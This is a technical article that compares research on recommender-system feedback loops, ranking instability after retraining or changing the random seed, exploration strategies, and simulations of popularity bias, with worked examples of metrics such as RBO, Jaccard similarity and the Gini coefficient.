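Burghardt and Lerman measure the student's accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it declines. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.25 gives a squared difference of 0.5625 if the agent accepts and 0.0625 if it declines.

No model can reach zero, since the agents' decisions are partly random. Even the teacher, whose probabilities are all exactly right, would average 0.175 over all pairs at a β of 0. A model that predicted the overall acceptance rate of 0.25 for everyone would average 0.188, so learning the agents' tastes can improve the score by at most about 0.012. At a β of 0.4, the two averages are 0.243 and 0.248, so scores are higher and there is less room for improvement even without feedback.

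The score also depends on which pairs go into the average. An item that agents accept 35% of the time has an unavoidable error of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23, compared with 0.16 for an item they accept 20% of the time. If the score covers only pairs the system has already shown, a rule that finds better items early gets a worse score for doing so. A fair comparison subtracts the teacher's own error on the same pairs.

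In a further check, Burghardt and Lerman draw a separate β for each agent-item pair, at random between 0 and 1. This adds 800,000 separate differences in taste, which no student model with five numbers per agent can learn. If all items had equal exposure, the correlation between popularity and quality would still be about 0.93 at step 100, because these differences mostly cancel out over thousands of agents.

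### Every lead disappears by step 200

The instability can't last past step 200, because agents never see an item twice and by then every agent has seen every item once, whichever strategy the system used. A has its 800 choices, but B now has its 1,400. The correlation between popularity and quality must then be above 0.99 at a β of 0 and about 0.98 at a β of 0.4, even if the greedy rule recommended the wrong items for the first half of the run.

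The simulation is therefore about which items get their chance first. An early lead can last for a hundred steps, but it has to end, because an item that has reached all 4,000 agents can't reach any more. Item A's lead on the one-item site reinforced itself without this limit, since the same item could win every visit under the greedy rule.

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) describes feedback loops in which "small early fluctuations compound into large and irreversible disparities". Lerman supports this with the Music Lab experiment on real listeners rather than with the simulation, which could not have shown that disparities are irreversible because its design reverses all of them.

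On a real platform, though, hardly anyone gets through half the catalogue. Step 200 is the least realistic point in the run, and the early steps, when each agent has seen a few per cent of the items, are probably closer to ordinary use. But early counts are noisy even when exposure is fair. At step 10, the random rule would give a correlation with quality of only 0.90 at a β of 0, and 0.64 at a β of 0.4, so some of the variation between runs at that point comes from the small sample.

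Other parts of the design probably make the simulated recommender's job easier than a real one's. Tastes don't change, no new items or users arrive, and agents respond to the one item they are shown without position bias and without knowing what others chose. Hiding others' choices matters a lot, because signs of popularity would give an early leader a second advantage. The sparse starting data makes the job harder, since few established services have to recommend from an average of one response for every five users. A new service, or a new item on an old one, may be in a similar position, however.

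### What 10% at random buys

Under the greedy rule, B stays at four responses until the student recommends it. Under epsilon-greedy, random offers bring it about 20 more by step 10, about 113 by step 50 and about 268 by step 100, even if the student never recommends it. With 20 responses, the typical error in B's estimate is 11 percentage points. With 113, it is 4.5 points, which is small enough to tell a 35% item from an average one. In practice, the student would start recommending B well before step 100, and B's early bad luck would matter much less.

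With a perfect student, replacing a tenth of the offers with random ones would lose only about 2% of the choices, because a random item is not that much worse than a recommended one. With an imperfect student, better estimates can offset some or all of this loss.

Both the speed and the loss from random offers depend on the simulation's proportions. It has 20 agents per item, so a 10% share of random offers gives each item about two random showings per step. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, by Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, starts its simulation from datasets with far fewer users per item. Its larger MovieLens dataset has 5,949 users and 2,810 films, or about two users per film. With one offer per user per step and the same 10% random share, a film would need about 95 steps to collect the 20 random showings that B gets in ten. An item in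 the paper's Amazon music data, which has 10,631 users and 8,594 items, would need about 160. A real catalogue also contains many items that almost nobody wants, which makes the loss from a random offer larger than it is here.

The exploration rate also doesn't have to stay at 10%. Che (2025), in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, treats the rate as a schedule to optimize and finds that the best schedule depends strongly on how many users arrive between model updates. Similar reasoning applies to this simulation. A random offer at step 1 can improve 199 later recommendations to the same agent, while one at step 199 can improve only the last, so it would make sense to explore a lot at first and then stop.

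Exploration can also be more organized than showing users random items. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes a recommender that, like this one, offers each item to a user only once. The recommender mixes greedy steps with two kinds of exploration. Users sometimes get random items, and at other times they all rate the next item in the same shuffled sequence. The shared sequence gives users some ratings in common, which helps the recommender find people with similar tastes.

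Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2025), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, try to do without random recommendations. Their method estimates how a user would rate an item if the system showed it, rather than how users have rated the items it chose to show them. It does this by adjusting for the system's earlier predictions, which in their account are the only way the loop distorts the data. In simulated environments, it gave better recommendations than earlier corrections did. However, it seems unlikely to help B under a strictly greedy rule, because an adjustment can change how much each recorded response counts, but B gets no new responses between the start and step 121. The method would still need some other source of variation in what people see.

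### Later simulations have no fixed quality to compare with

Two simulations from 2026 are more realistic in several respects, but they answer different questions. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) starts from real shopping and music records, retrains a range of recommenders periodically, and lets users choose the same item again. Each user picks from the recommended list with a set probability, and otherwise from a personal set of 40% generally popular items, 40% items from the user's own history and 20% unfamiliar ones. B might therefore get its first customers without being recommended. The simulation removes the two most artificial features of Burghardt and Lerman's design, which offers each item only once and makes users depend entirely on the recommender.

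But when these users choose for themselves, an item's appeal depends partly on how popular it already is, so they have no fixed probability of liking it. That may well be realistic, but it means items have no independent quality to compare with their popularity. Barlacchi and colleagues measure the variety of what users consume and how concentrated demand becomes, not whether the same items become the most popular in each run.

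Holzleitner and colleagues go further in this direction by having each simulated user pick one of 30 recommended items with equal probability and rate it from the same distribution whatever the item is. Every difference in the items' later popularity therefore comes from the starting data, the recommender and chance. They retrain the recommender after each round and run every simulation five times, but they report averages over the five runs. Those averages are suited to comparing recommenders, but they don't show how much an item's popularity varies between runs. If item A gets 300 choices and item B gets none in half the runs, and the reverse happens in the other half, both average 150 and look equally successful.

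## Retraining after a single interaction is removed

In the simulations, early differences mattered because they changed what users saw next. Retraining sensitivity doesn't depend on this feedback loop. Oh and colleagues (2022) measured it by deleting one recorded interaction, such as one user playing one song, then retraining the model and comparing every user's recommendation list before and after.

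The study measures instability by how much the recommendation lists differ when the model is trained with and without the removed interaction. It also measures accuracy, meaning how high the model ranks the item the user actually chose next, but it doesn't measure quality. Its models are sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones, unlike matrix factorization, which ignores the order.

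### Two ways to compare lists

Suppose a model ranks five films for Ben, and then ranks them again after retraining:

| Rank | Before | After | Films in common so far | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Heist film | Heist film | 1 of 1 | 0.100 |
| 2 | Spy film | Romance | 1 of 2 | 0.090 |
| 3 | Romance | Western | 2 of 3 | 0.081 |
| 4 | Musical | Spy film | 3 of 4 | 0.073 |
| 5 | Western | Musical | 5 of 5 | 0.066 |

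Top-K Jaccard similarity compares only the first K places. It is the number of items in both top-K lists divided by the number in at least one. The top-three lists share two films and contain four different films in total, so their similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The order within the top three doesn't affect the similarity.

Jaccard similarity is lower than the share of items that stay. Ben kept two of his three films, but the score is 0.5. For lists of ten, a score of 0.5 means that between six and seven items stayed.

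Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, takes account of order. At each depth d, it takes the share of items that the two top-d lists have in common, and it gives more weight to the top of the list:

RBO = (1 - p) × the sum over d of p^(d-1) × (items in common in the top d)/d.

The constant p is usually 0.9, which gives the weights in the table. The weighted sum for Ben's lists is 0.319. Two identical lists of five would get only 0.410, because the remaining weight belongs to deeper ranks, so we divide 0.319 by 0.410 and get 0.78. With a thousand items, the weights add up to almost exactly 1, so this correction is unnecessary.

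### One interaction among 190,000

Oh and colleagues used datasets of Last.fm song plays, Foursquare check-ins, Wikipedia page edits and Reddit posts. Each dataset has 980 to 4,675 users and about 134,000 to 1.3 million interactions. They trained on the first 90% of each user's history and tested on the rest.

They made two kinds of change. In one, they picked an interaction at random. In the other, they looked for the change that would do the most damage, estimating how many later interactions each one could influence. These are the RBO scores on Foursquare, which has 192,602 interactions:

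| Model | Random deletion | Most damaging deletion | Most damaging replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| TiSASRec | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| JODIE | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| LatentCross | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

All four models are neural networks. LSTM and TiSASRec used only a user's latest 50 choices, which Oh and colleagues think restricts how far one change can spread. JODIE and LatentCross had no such limit on the choices they used.

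Deleting a random interaction hardly changed accuracy. The largest change in any model's mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the item the user chose, was 0.0009. Rankings can change without affecting this measure because it depends only on the chosen item's rank. If Ben goes on to watch the heist film, both of his lists get a perfect score because both rank it first, whatever the order of the other four films. The lists changed more for users whose next choices the model predicted badly.

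The RBO scores have a problem, though. Oh and colleagues say two randomly shuffled lists would score about 0.5, but with p at 0.9, their formula gives about 10 divided by the number of items, or 0.002 for Foursquare's 5,597 places. An unweighted average over all depths would give 0.5.

*FINEST* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, reports both measures, which allows a check on the RBO scores. In one test, an LSTM had an average RBO of 0.646 and an average top-10 Jaccard similarity of 0.114, meaning the lists shared about two of their first ten items. At p = 0.9, the highest possible average RBO for such lists is about 0.66, and reaching it would take a very contrived arrangement. The published scores therefore probably give the lower ranks much more weight than the formula does. If so, an RBO of 0.78 is only a little more than halfway from a random shuffle to identical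 lists, and the Jaccard scores are a better guide to what users would see.

### How Ana's data changes Ben's list

Ben's list can change even when his own data doesn't. In the first example, with three users and three films, matrix factorization gave Ben a score of 0.45 for the spy film because Ana had chosen both that film and the heist film, which was Ben's only choice.

If we delete Ana's choice of the spy film, nobody in the table has chosen it. The best fit now reproduces the table exactly, and Ben's score for the spy film falls from 0.45 to 0. The film was Ben's top suggestion, but it now ties with the romance. The model uses the same numbers for the spy film when scoring it for every user, so changing Ana's record also changes Ben's score.

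This change is reasonable, because Ana's choice was the only evidence that heist fans like the spy film. A large change is harder to justify when the model still has 190,000 other interactions. Oh and colleagues give two explanations. Neural networks learn in small steps, and each step starts from the result of the previous one. Deleting an interaction changes one step slightly, which changes every later step, and the difference can grow over many passes through the data. Training also rewards the model for putting the right next item near the top, but does little to determine the order of the rest. If two places have scores of 0.501 and 0.500, a tiny change can swap them without affecting accuracy.

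### Data or chance?

Oh and colleagues fixed the random seed and the initial parameters, so both models would have been identical without the deletion. The deletion must therefore have triggered the difference. But it may have changed the lists simply by disturbing the training, as a new seed would, rather than through any information in the deleted interaction.

This seems to be what happened, at least with the LSTM. Its RBO was 0.78 whether the deleted interaction was random or one of the users' latest, and the most damaging deletion lowered it only to 0.77. Replacing a random interaction instead of deleting it also gave 0.78. If the model were responding to what the interaction revealed about people's tastes, the choice of interaction should have mattered more.

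For LatentCross, the choice of which interaction to delete mattered. Deleting a user's latest interaction gave a score of 0.96, deleting the earliest gave 0.86, and the most damaging deletion gave 0.67. This difference may depend more on when the interaction appears in training than on the information it contains. If a model trains on the data in chronological order, an early change can affect more of the later training steps.

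A third model, trained on the full data with a different seed, would help separate the two explanations. If its lists differed from the original model's as much as the lists after the deletion did, the deletion would look like just another source of noise. The 2022 study repeats its experiment with several seeds but always compares two models with the same seed, so it can't show how much the lists change when only the seed changes.

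More recent work on a related task makes the noise explanation more plausible. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) studied models that fill in missing facts in a database, such as which diseases a drug treats. The study varied the models' starting numbers, the order of the training data, the random choice of false examples, and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. Varying any one of these alone changed the predictions about as much as varying all four together. So did changing the graphics processor while keeping every random seed fixed.

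Varying all four did not cause more change than varying one, as it should have if their effects were separate and added up. Almost any disturbance seems to be enough to change the result of training, and the size of the change seems to depend mostly on the model. On one dataset, two training runs of a model called RotatE shared an average of only 4.3 of their top ten answers, although the standard deviation of its accuracy across seeds was just 0.001. Two runs of another model, TransE, shared nearly eight.

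*From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) found a similar disagreement in a system that matches drug molecules with proteins. Three models that differed only in their seed had accuracy scores between 0.908 and 0.922 out of 1 but proposed different candidates for laboratory tests. Near-ties could explain much of this instability, because a small change in scores can reorder items that are almost level.

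*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) named the problem of almost equally accurate models making conflicting predictions. This problem also affects working recommenders. In *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, Shamir and Lin (2022) compared identically configured Google models and found average differences of up to about 20% in the predicted chance that a user would respond to an item. For example, one model might predict 2.2% and the other 1.8%. Models still differed when they started from the same initial values, because large systems train on many machines at once and don't process the data in exactly the same order each time.

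Seeds can also affect which method looks best. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) trained recent recommenders on MovieLens, using seven seeds for each. For one model, TIGER, the share of users whose next film appeared in the top ten ranged from 28.4% to 30.5% across seeds. That 2.1-point range is about twice the 1.1-point gap between TIGER's average and that of the model it was compared with. Yet most studies report only one run, according to *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025).

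### Plain matrix factorization

Neither the 2022 study nor the 2024 follow-up tried the deletion test on matrix factorization, but Gabbolini and colleagues measured its sensitivity to the random seed. They trained three versions of it ten times on each of five datasets, changing only the starting numbers. These are the top-10 Jaccard similarities between the first model's lists and those of the other nine:

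| Dataset | Share of cells filled | BPR-MF | Funk-MF | P-MF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens | 2.51% | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Last.fm | 0.81% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Pinterest | 0.16% | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| CiteULike | 0.14% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| BookCrossing | 0.06% | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The lists shared nearly nine of ten items in the best case and about one of ten in the worst. A score of 0.49 means that about a third of the recommended items changed, so Gabbolini and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe scores below 0.5 as more than half of the items changing. Still, the lists for the three sparsest datasets depend heavily on chance.

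So matrix factorization can be very unstable even without a neural network, but it doesn't have to be. Versions that calculate the best fit directly, as the three-film example did, don't depend on random starting numbers, so any change after a deletion comes from the data, apart from ties.

The result also depends on whether we compare the items a model can recommend or the lists it gives each user. Schmidt and Hahn (2020), in *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty*, varied two settings of a collaborative-filtering model and found that most versions made very similar sets of items available to users. Two models can have nearly the same set of items available and still give the same user different lists.

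Gabbolini and colleagues made the lists more stable by sharing information between similar items and between similar users. Each item's or user's numbers become a weighted sum that includes those of its nearest neighbours, so a rarely chosen item's numbers also depend on its neighbours' data. This raised the Jaccard similarity in all 15 combinations of method and dataset, and usually improved accuracy on less popular items.

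### Training a model to keep its ranks

Oh and colleagues designed FINEST to stabilize a trained sequential recommender. FINEST first saves the model's ranked lists for the training data as a reference. It then trains the model further, usually for 50 passes, while randomly deleting, replacing or inserting about 1% of the interactions in each pass. This training still teaches the model to predict the next item, but adds a penalty when its ranking departs from the reference.

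One part of the penalty applies to neighbours in the reference list. If the heist film was directly above the spy film and their scores are now 0.60 and 0.55, the penalty is 0.55 - 0.60 + 0.1 = 0.05. The penalty is zero only when the heist film leads by at least 0.1, so the method widens narrow gaps as well as correcting swaps. The other part keeps items just below the top K from moving into it.

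To test it, Oh and colleagues changed 0.1% of the training interactions rather than just one. That is more than 1,000 plays on Last.fm, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2022. The top-10 Jaccard similarities after random deletions were:

| Model | Last.fm, original | Last.fm, FINEST | Foursquare, original | Foursquare, FINEST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TiSASRec | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
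| BERT4Rec | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| LSTM | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

For TiSASRec, this raises the number of shared items from about four out of ten to about eight. But the lists are still far from stable. When the deletions were chosen to do the most damage, the LSTM on Foursquare improved only from 0.11 to 0.22, or from about two shared items to between three and four.

Accuracy on Last.fm improved slightly for all three models. BERT4Rec's mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.158 to 0.168 with the ranking penalty and to 0.167 without it. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the extra training on altered data, and the penalty mainly improved stability.

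The method starts from a trained model, then needs reference lists for every training example and many more passes through the data. On a machine with five high-end graphics processors, it took 6.6 hours for a MovieLens dataset with 10 million interactions and 9.7 hours for 7.8 million interactions from the games platform Steam. Oh and colleagues suggest how to adapt it to collaborative filtering that ignores order, but leave testing this to future work.

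Shamir and Lin reduced the differences without tying the new model to an old one. They smoothed the sharp corner in a function that many neural networks use at every layer. In one advertising system, this reduced the average difference between two models' predictions from 17% to 7.5%. Averaging three copies of the model reduced it only to 12%.

### Stable lists can still be wrong

A recommender that showed everyone the same ten bestsellers would get an almost perfect stability score, since deleting one interaction would rarely change the list, but it would ignore individual tastes. Gabbolini and colleagues report a less extreme case. On MovieLens, sharing information between neighbours raised BPR-MF's Jaccard similarity from 0.78 to 0.95, but the share of users' less popular choices that appeared in its top ten recommendations fell from 5.1% to 3.9%.

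FINEST keeps the original model's ranking whether or not it was right. If item B ranks low because of four unlucky early responses, the penalty helps keep it there. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some lists ought to change, such as those of a new user for whom every interaction is important evidence.

A recommender also has to adapt to new data. Lavoura and colleagues tested this on Goodreads book ratings by giving half the items in the later period new identities, so that the models had to learn them from scratch. A nearest-neighbour method kept its accuracy on the earlier period best but adapted least to the later one, where retraining raised its accuracy by 0.18, compared with 0.28 for matrix factorization.

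The deletion test also stops after one retraining, so users never react to the new lists. Over many retrainings, the gap might grow, as Shamir and Lin expect when recommendations become training data. It might instead shrink, as the error in item A's estimate did once people had seen the item.

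## Simulations that disagree on whether the loop makes popular items more popular

In Burghardt and Lerman's simulation, early chance helped decide which items became popular. Results from other simulations differ on whether the loop also concentrates choices on popular items over time. Most show growing concentration, but in one, recommendations start out popular and then become less so. None of them measures whether the same items would become popular in another run.

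### Opposite trends on the same film data

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 rounds of recommendation, starting from MovieLens ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. In each round, they trained a recommender, simulated each user picking one film from a list, with films near the top more likely to be picked, and added the new ratings to the training data. They tested BPR (matrix factorization trained to rank chosen items above the rest), a nearest-neighbour method and a popularity chart. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, most steeply for BPR, and the number of different films recommended across all users fell.

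Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, found the reverse with matrix factorization and the same ratings. Their simulated users picked at random from each list for 150 steps and always gave positive feedback. Their first picks were more popular than the films in their histories, but the popularity of their picks then fell for almost every user.

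The two results are compatible because the studies measure popularity differently. Yao and colleagues never retrain the model during a simulation. Each choice updates the user's numbers, but the films' numbers and popularity counts stay fixed. The system never offers a film the user has already chosen.

Suppose 100 users get recommendations from a popularity chart whose top three films have 60, 50 and 40 choices. Everyone takes the most popular film they haven't seen, and the counts become 100, 80 and 70. A user who had already taken the top film now takes the second. The popularity of this user's choices has fallen from 60 to 50 by the starting counts, but risen from 60 to 80 by the current counts. If the counts are fixed, the popularity of even a pure popularity chart's recommendations must decline, since each user can only move down the chart. In Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, the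 chart's recommendations became more popular.

The decline that Yao and colleagues found reflects a single user running out of popular films while the model stays the same, so it isn't evidence that the loop reduces popularity bias. Users who preferred popular films had steeper declines, which fits this explanation.

Yao and colleagues also tested a working recommender with millions of items, too many for any user to exhaust. Each simulated user started with one random item, on average at the 50th percentile of popularity. The first recommendation raised the average by about 34 points, and it barely changed after that. After 50 steps, it was at the 83rd percentile, and 41% of users had an upward trend in popularity.

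The rise that Mansoury and colleagues found needs some care too. They offer a short derivation to show that the loop must amplify the bias. Let P be the average popularity of the films in the data, and suppose that recommended films exceed it by θ. If users add K choices to the D already recorded, the new average is

(D × P + K(P + θ)) / (D + K) = P + Kθ/(D + K).

With about a million ratings and at most 6,040 new ones per round, the average popularity of the data moves towards that of the recommendations by at most 0.6% of the gap each round, or about 11% over 20 rounds if the gap stays the same. But the derivation doesn't prove that the recommended films become more popular on average, because the gap might shrink. If the data's average popularity P rises from 100 to 101 while the gap θ falls from 50 to 40, the average popularity of recommended films drops from 150 to 141. The evidence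 for amplification therefore comes from the simulation.

Raw counts also rise simply because the data grow. Holzleitner and colleagues calculate that, with about two users per film in their MovieLens data, even random recommendations would add about two choices per film per round. The average popularity of the films their recommenders suggested grew markedly faster than that over 50 rounds.

### Separating the loop from the model

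Lin and colleagues showed that a biased model can favour popular items without any loop. To measure what the loop adds, a simulation needs a comparison in which the model doesn't learn from its own recommendations.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) compares training once with training every round in a simulation of 100 users, with ten new items arriving each round. Each user has a fixed utility for each item, meaning how much the user would benefit from it. Users know roughly 98% of that utility before choosing. They pick the item with the highest product of known utility and n^-0.8, where n is the item's position in the list. This position bias is so strong that a user takes the tenth item over the first only if its known utility is more than 6.3 times as high.

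Chaney and colleagues mainly measured how similar users' choices were. They paired each user with the most similar other user according to the recommender, took the Jaccard similarity of the items the two had chosen, and subtracted the similarity the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations. When the recommender was trained only once, users' choices became slightly more similar than the ideal and then returned to that level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made choices more similar than the ideal. When users were paired at random instead, the popularity chart had the largest effect, followed by matrix factorization and a method based on friends' choices.

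Some of the difference in this comparison may come from poor early data rather than from the repeated training. The model trained once had 5,000 choices from 50 rounds of random recommendations of new items, while the repeatedly trained one started after ten rounds, with only 1,000 choices.

The evidence on utility is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The title says utility decreases, but the abstract says only that the loop makes users more alike "without increasing utility". Users who got less utility than ideal recommendations would have given them tended to be more similar to their partners. But a model that misjudges a user's unusual taste could cause both the lost utility and the similarity, so the correlation doesn't show that similarity caused the loss.

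In Chaney and colleagues' simulations, matrix factorization and a method based on item descriptions made users about equally alike, but demand was more concentrated under matrix factorization, as measured by the Gini coefficient. They show Gini coefficients only for repeated training, so these figures compare recommenders and don't isolate the effect of retraining.

Zhu and Zhao (2022), in *Evolution of Popularity Bias*, separate three possible causes of popularity bias: some items appeal to more people, the model exaggerates the difference, and the loop feeds the result back into training. They filled in the missing values in real rating data to decide which of 1,000 users like which items. An item's audience size is the number of users who like it, and its quality is that number divided by 1,000.

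Their measure of bias is unlike the ordinary Gini coefficient. They divide each item's clicks by its audience size to get a click rate, r, and order the M items from the smallest audience to the largest. The bias is then

the sum over i of (2i - M - 1)rᵢ, divided by M times the sum of all rᵢ.

Suppose 100, 200 and 400 users like three films, respectively. If the films get 50, 100 and 200 clicks, every click rate is 50% and the bias is 0, although the ordinary Gini coefficient of the clicks is 0.29. If they get 10, 60 and 240 clicks, the rates are 10%, 30% and 60%, and the bias is (-0.2 + 0 + 1.2)/3 = 0.33. The measure therefore excludes differences in clicks that are proportional to appeal.

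Zhu and Zhao simulated 40,000 visits and retrained the model after every 50. Random recommendations had almost no bias. Matrix factorization quickly became almost as biased as a popularity chart and stayed that way, although it got far more clicks. Eventually even random recommendations got more clicks than the chart.

To remove the loop, they trained the model only on clicks from additional random recommendations. Popularity bias still grew, but much more slowly. They conclude that differences in audience size and the model's own bias are the main sources of popularity bias, and that the loop intensifies them.

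However, the amount of data may explain part of this difference. If users like 6.6% of the films, as in their MovieLens data, a random list of 20 gets about 0.5 clicks after allowing for position bias, while a perfect list gets about 7. The model in the loop can therefore collect training data many times faster. In Zhu and Zhao's tests on fixed datasets, bias first rose and then fell as the data became denser. We would expect slower growth from the smaller dataset even if the loop had no effect. Giving both models the same number of clicks would have made the comparison cleaner.

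### Two years of shopping and listening

In these simulations, users mostly choose from the system's lists. Barlacchi and colleagues instead vary the share of choices taken from recommendations, which they call the adoption rate. They test 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%.

After filtering, the Amazon data have 1,021 users and 1,448 items, which appear to be kinds of goods, such as coffee, rather than individual products. The Last.fm data have 366 users and 9,254 artists. Barlacchi and colleagues train each recommender on real records from the first months, then simulate two years. Each user makes as many choices per day as in the real data. Recommended choices come from a list of 20 items, and higher-scoring items are more likely to be picked. The model retrains every month. After the first year, each retraining uses the original data plus the latest 12 months.

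In this simulation, popularity affects what users pick even when they choose for themselves. If we leave out random noise, a bonus for rare items and a setting for how much each user explores, an item that people have chosen s times gets a weight of (1 + s)^G, where G is the Gini coefficient of the user's own past choices. For a user with G = 0.5, an item with 399 purchases has twice the weight of one with 99. As a user's purchases become more uneven, G rises and popular items become more attractive to that user. Popular items can therefore become more popular even if nobody uses the recommender. Without a separate measure of quality, we also can't tell whether the items that become most popular are better than the others.

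The main measure is the Gini coefficient of total purchases or plays per item after two years. On Amazon it generally rises with the adoption rate, but how much depends on the recommender:

| Recommender | Share of Amazon items it recommended before the simulation | Change in Gini with more adoption, Amazon | Change in Gini with more adoption, Last.fm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpectralCF | 1.7% | Steep rise, from 0.71 to 0.95 | Small |
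| DCN-V2 | 4.1% | Steep rise | Small |
| BPR | 7.5% | Steep rise | Small |
| NGCF, NeuMF, DeepFM, SGL | 39% to 71% | Mostly a rise that levels off | Small |
| ItemKNN | 61% | Smallest change | Small, with the lowest Gini of all |

SpectralCF is a graph-based model, DCN-V2 is a neural network that also uses descriptions of users and items, and ItemKNN recommends items that often occur with the user's past choices. With SpectralCF, raising adoption from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced electrical outlet purchases by 86%. ItemKNN also shifted some demand to less popular items.

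Coverage figures from Barlacchi and colleagues' accuracy tests suggest an explanation that doesn't require a feedback loop. The three recommenders that concentrated demand most already recommended the fewest different items before the simulation started. SpectralCF recommended only about 25 of the 1,448 items across all users. If all purchases were spread evenly over 25 items, the Gini coefficient would be 1 - 25/1,448 = 0.98. So a model that never retrained could have produced most of the increase to 0.95. Barlacchi and colleagues don't simulate such a model, so it's hard to say how much retraining added.

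On Last.fm, the Gini coefficient was often highest at intermediate adoption rates, though the differences were modest. The top artists gained almost no new listeners, and their extra plays came from existing ones. On Amazon, the most popular items reached more people. The average similarity between users' purchase histories also more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption for SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2. The largest increase in similarity on Last.fm was about 15%.

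### End states and change over time

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of this work, concluded that the loop makes each person's purchases more varied while concentrating overall demand. The 2026 version calls the increase in individual variety illusory.

The conflict comes from comparing different things. Here are invented Gini coefficients for the average user's own purchases, where a higher number means less variety:

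| Adoption rate | Start | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

After two years, users who rely more on recommendations have more varied purchases. But both groups' purchases have become less varied over time, with each coefficient rising by 0.10. Barlacchi and colleagues found this pattern. Variety shrinks in every run, but a reader who saw only the final results would think that purchases diversify as the loop runs.

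"Illusory" is too strong, though. Comparing runs that differ only in adoption is the right way to measure adoption's effect, and after two years users in the higher-adoption runs still have more variety. Why variety falls over time is a separate question, and the recommender may not be the main cause, since Barlacchi and colleagues report that individual variety falls at every adoption rate they simulate, including zero.

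The way the measure is calculated may also explain part of the fall. Suppose someone buys coffee and one new item every month. After six months, they have bought coffee six times and six other items once each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.36. After 30 months the coefficient is 0.47, though their habits haven't changed. If the measure counts each user's whole history, as its definition suggests, it will rise for anyone with a regular purchase.

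This problem doesn't affect the Gini coefficient for total demand in the same way. If the chance of buying each item stayed constant, the totals would become less noisy as they grew, and the coefficient would tend to fall. Instead, the coefficient rose in both datasets, quickly at first and then more slowly, so demand probably did become more concentrated. On Amazon, the early rise was faster when adoption was higher, which points to the recommender as a cause. On Last.fm, the curves were similar at different adoption rates, so the users' built-in preference for popular and familiar artists may account for most of the rise.

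### Assumptions that could explain the disagreement

The simulations differ in several ways at once:

| Simulation | Do chosen items leave the pool? | Choices that bypass the recommender | Do users already favour popular items? | Retraining | Measure and result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chaney and colleagues | Yes | New items mixed in with the recommendations | No, but some tastes are more common | Once or every round | Similarity of users' choices: above ideal with repeated training |
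| Mansoury and colleagues | Repeat choices add nothing | None | No, but they favour high positions | Every round | Average popularity of recommendations: rises |
| Yao and colleagues, film model | Yes | None | Not in the main test | Never | Starting popularity of each user's choices: high, then falls |
| Zhu and Zhao | Not stated | None | Some items have larger audiences | Every 50 visits | Click rates relative to audience size: bias rises, then stays high |
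| Barlacchi and colleagues | No | 0% to 100% | Yes, in their own choices | Monthly | Gini of total demand: rises over time, and with adoption on Amazon |
| Holzleitner and colleagues | Not stated | None | No | Every round | Gini and average popularity: rise in nearly all cases |

The studies disagree most sharply about whether popularity falls or rises on MovieLens, because they measure it differently. The other columns are harder to assess because the studies differ in several assumptions at once.

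Still, Holzleitner and colleagues show that concentration can grow even when users don't favour popular items. Their simulated users picked from the list at random, yet the Gini coefficient rose for almost every recommender and dataset. One exception was NeuMF, a neural network, on the smallest film dataset, where choices became steadily more even.

Concentration is limited when chosen items leave the pool, as in Burghardt and Lerman's simulation, but not when people can repeatedly choose the same item, such as coffee. Choices made without the recommender weaken its influence, but they may add another popularity bias, as they do in Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation. The effect of the retraining schedule is the least clear because none of these studies varies only how often the model retrains.

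### Whether interventions keep working

An intervention that reduces popularity bias in one set of recommendations may become less effective after the model retrains on the results. For *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested an intervention over several rounds of retraining or on live users. More than half of those 24 reported only performance, such as clicks, so they don't show whether the bias stayed low.

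A fixed correction for popularity bias can become too weak as the data grow denser and more uneven. Zhu and Zhao, for example, divided each item's predicted score by its number of clicks raised to a power α. With α = 0.5, the score of an item with 400 clicks is divided by 20 and that of an item with 100 clicks by 10. When α stayed constant, bias was lower than without the correction but kept growing. When α started at zero and increased gradually, bias rose at first but eventually fell below the level with a constant α.

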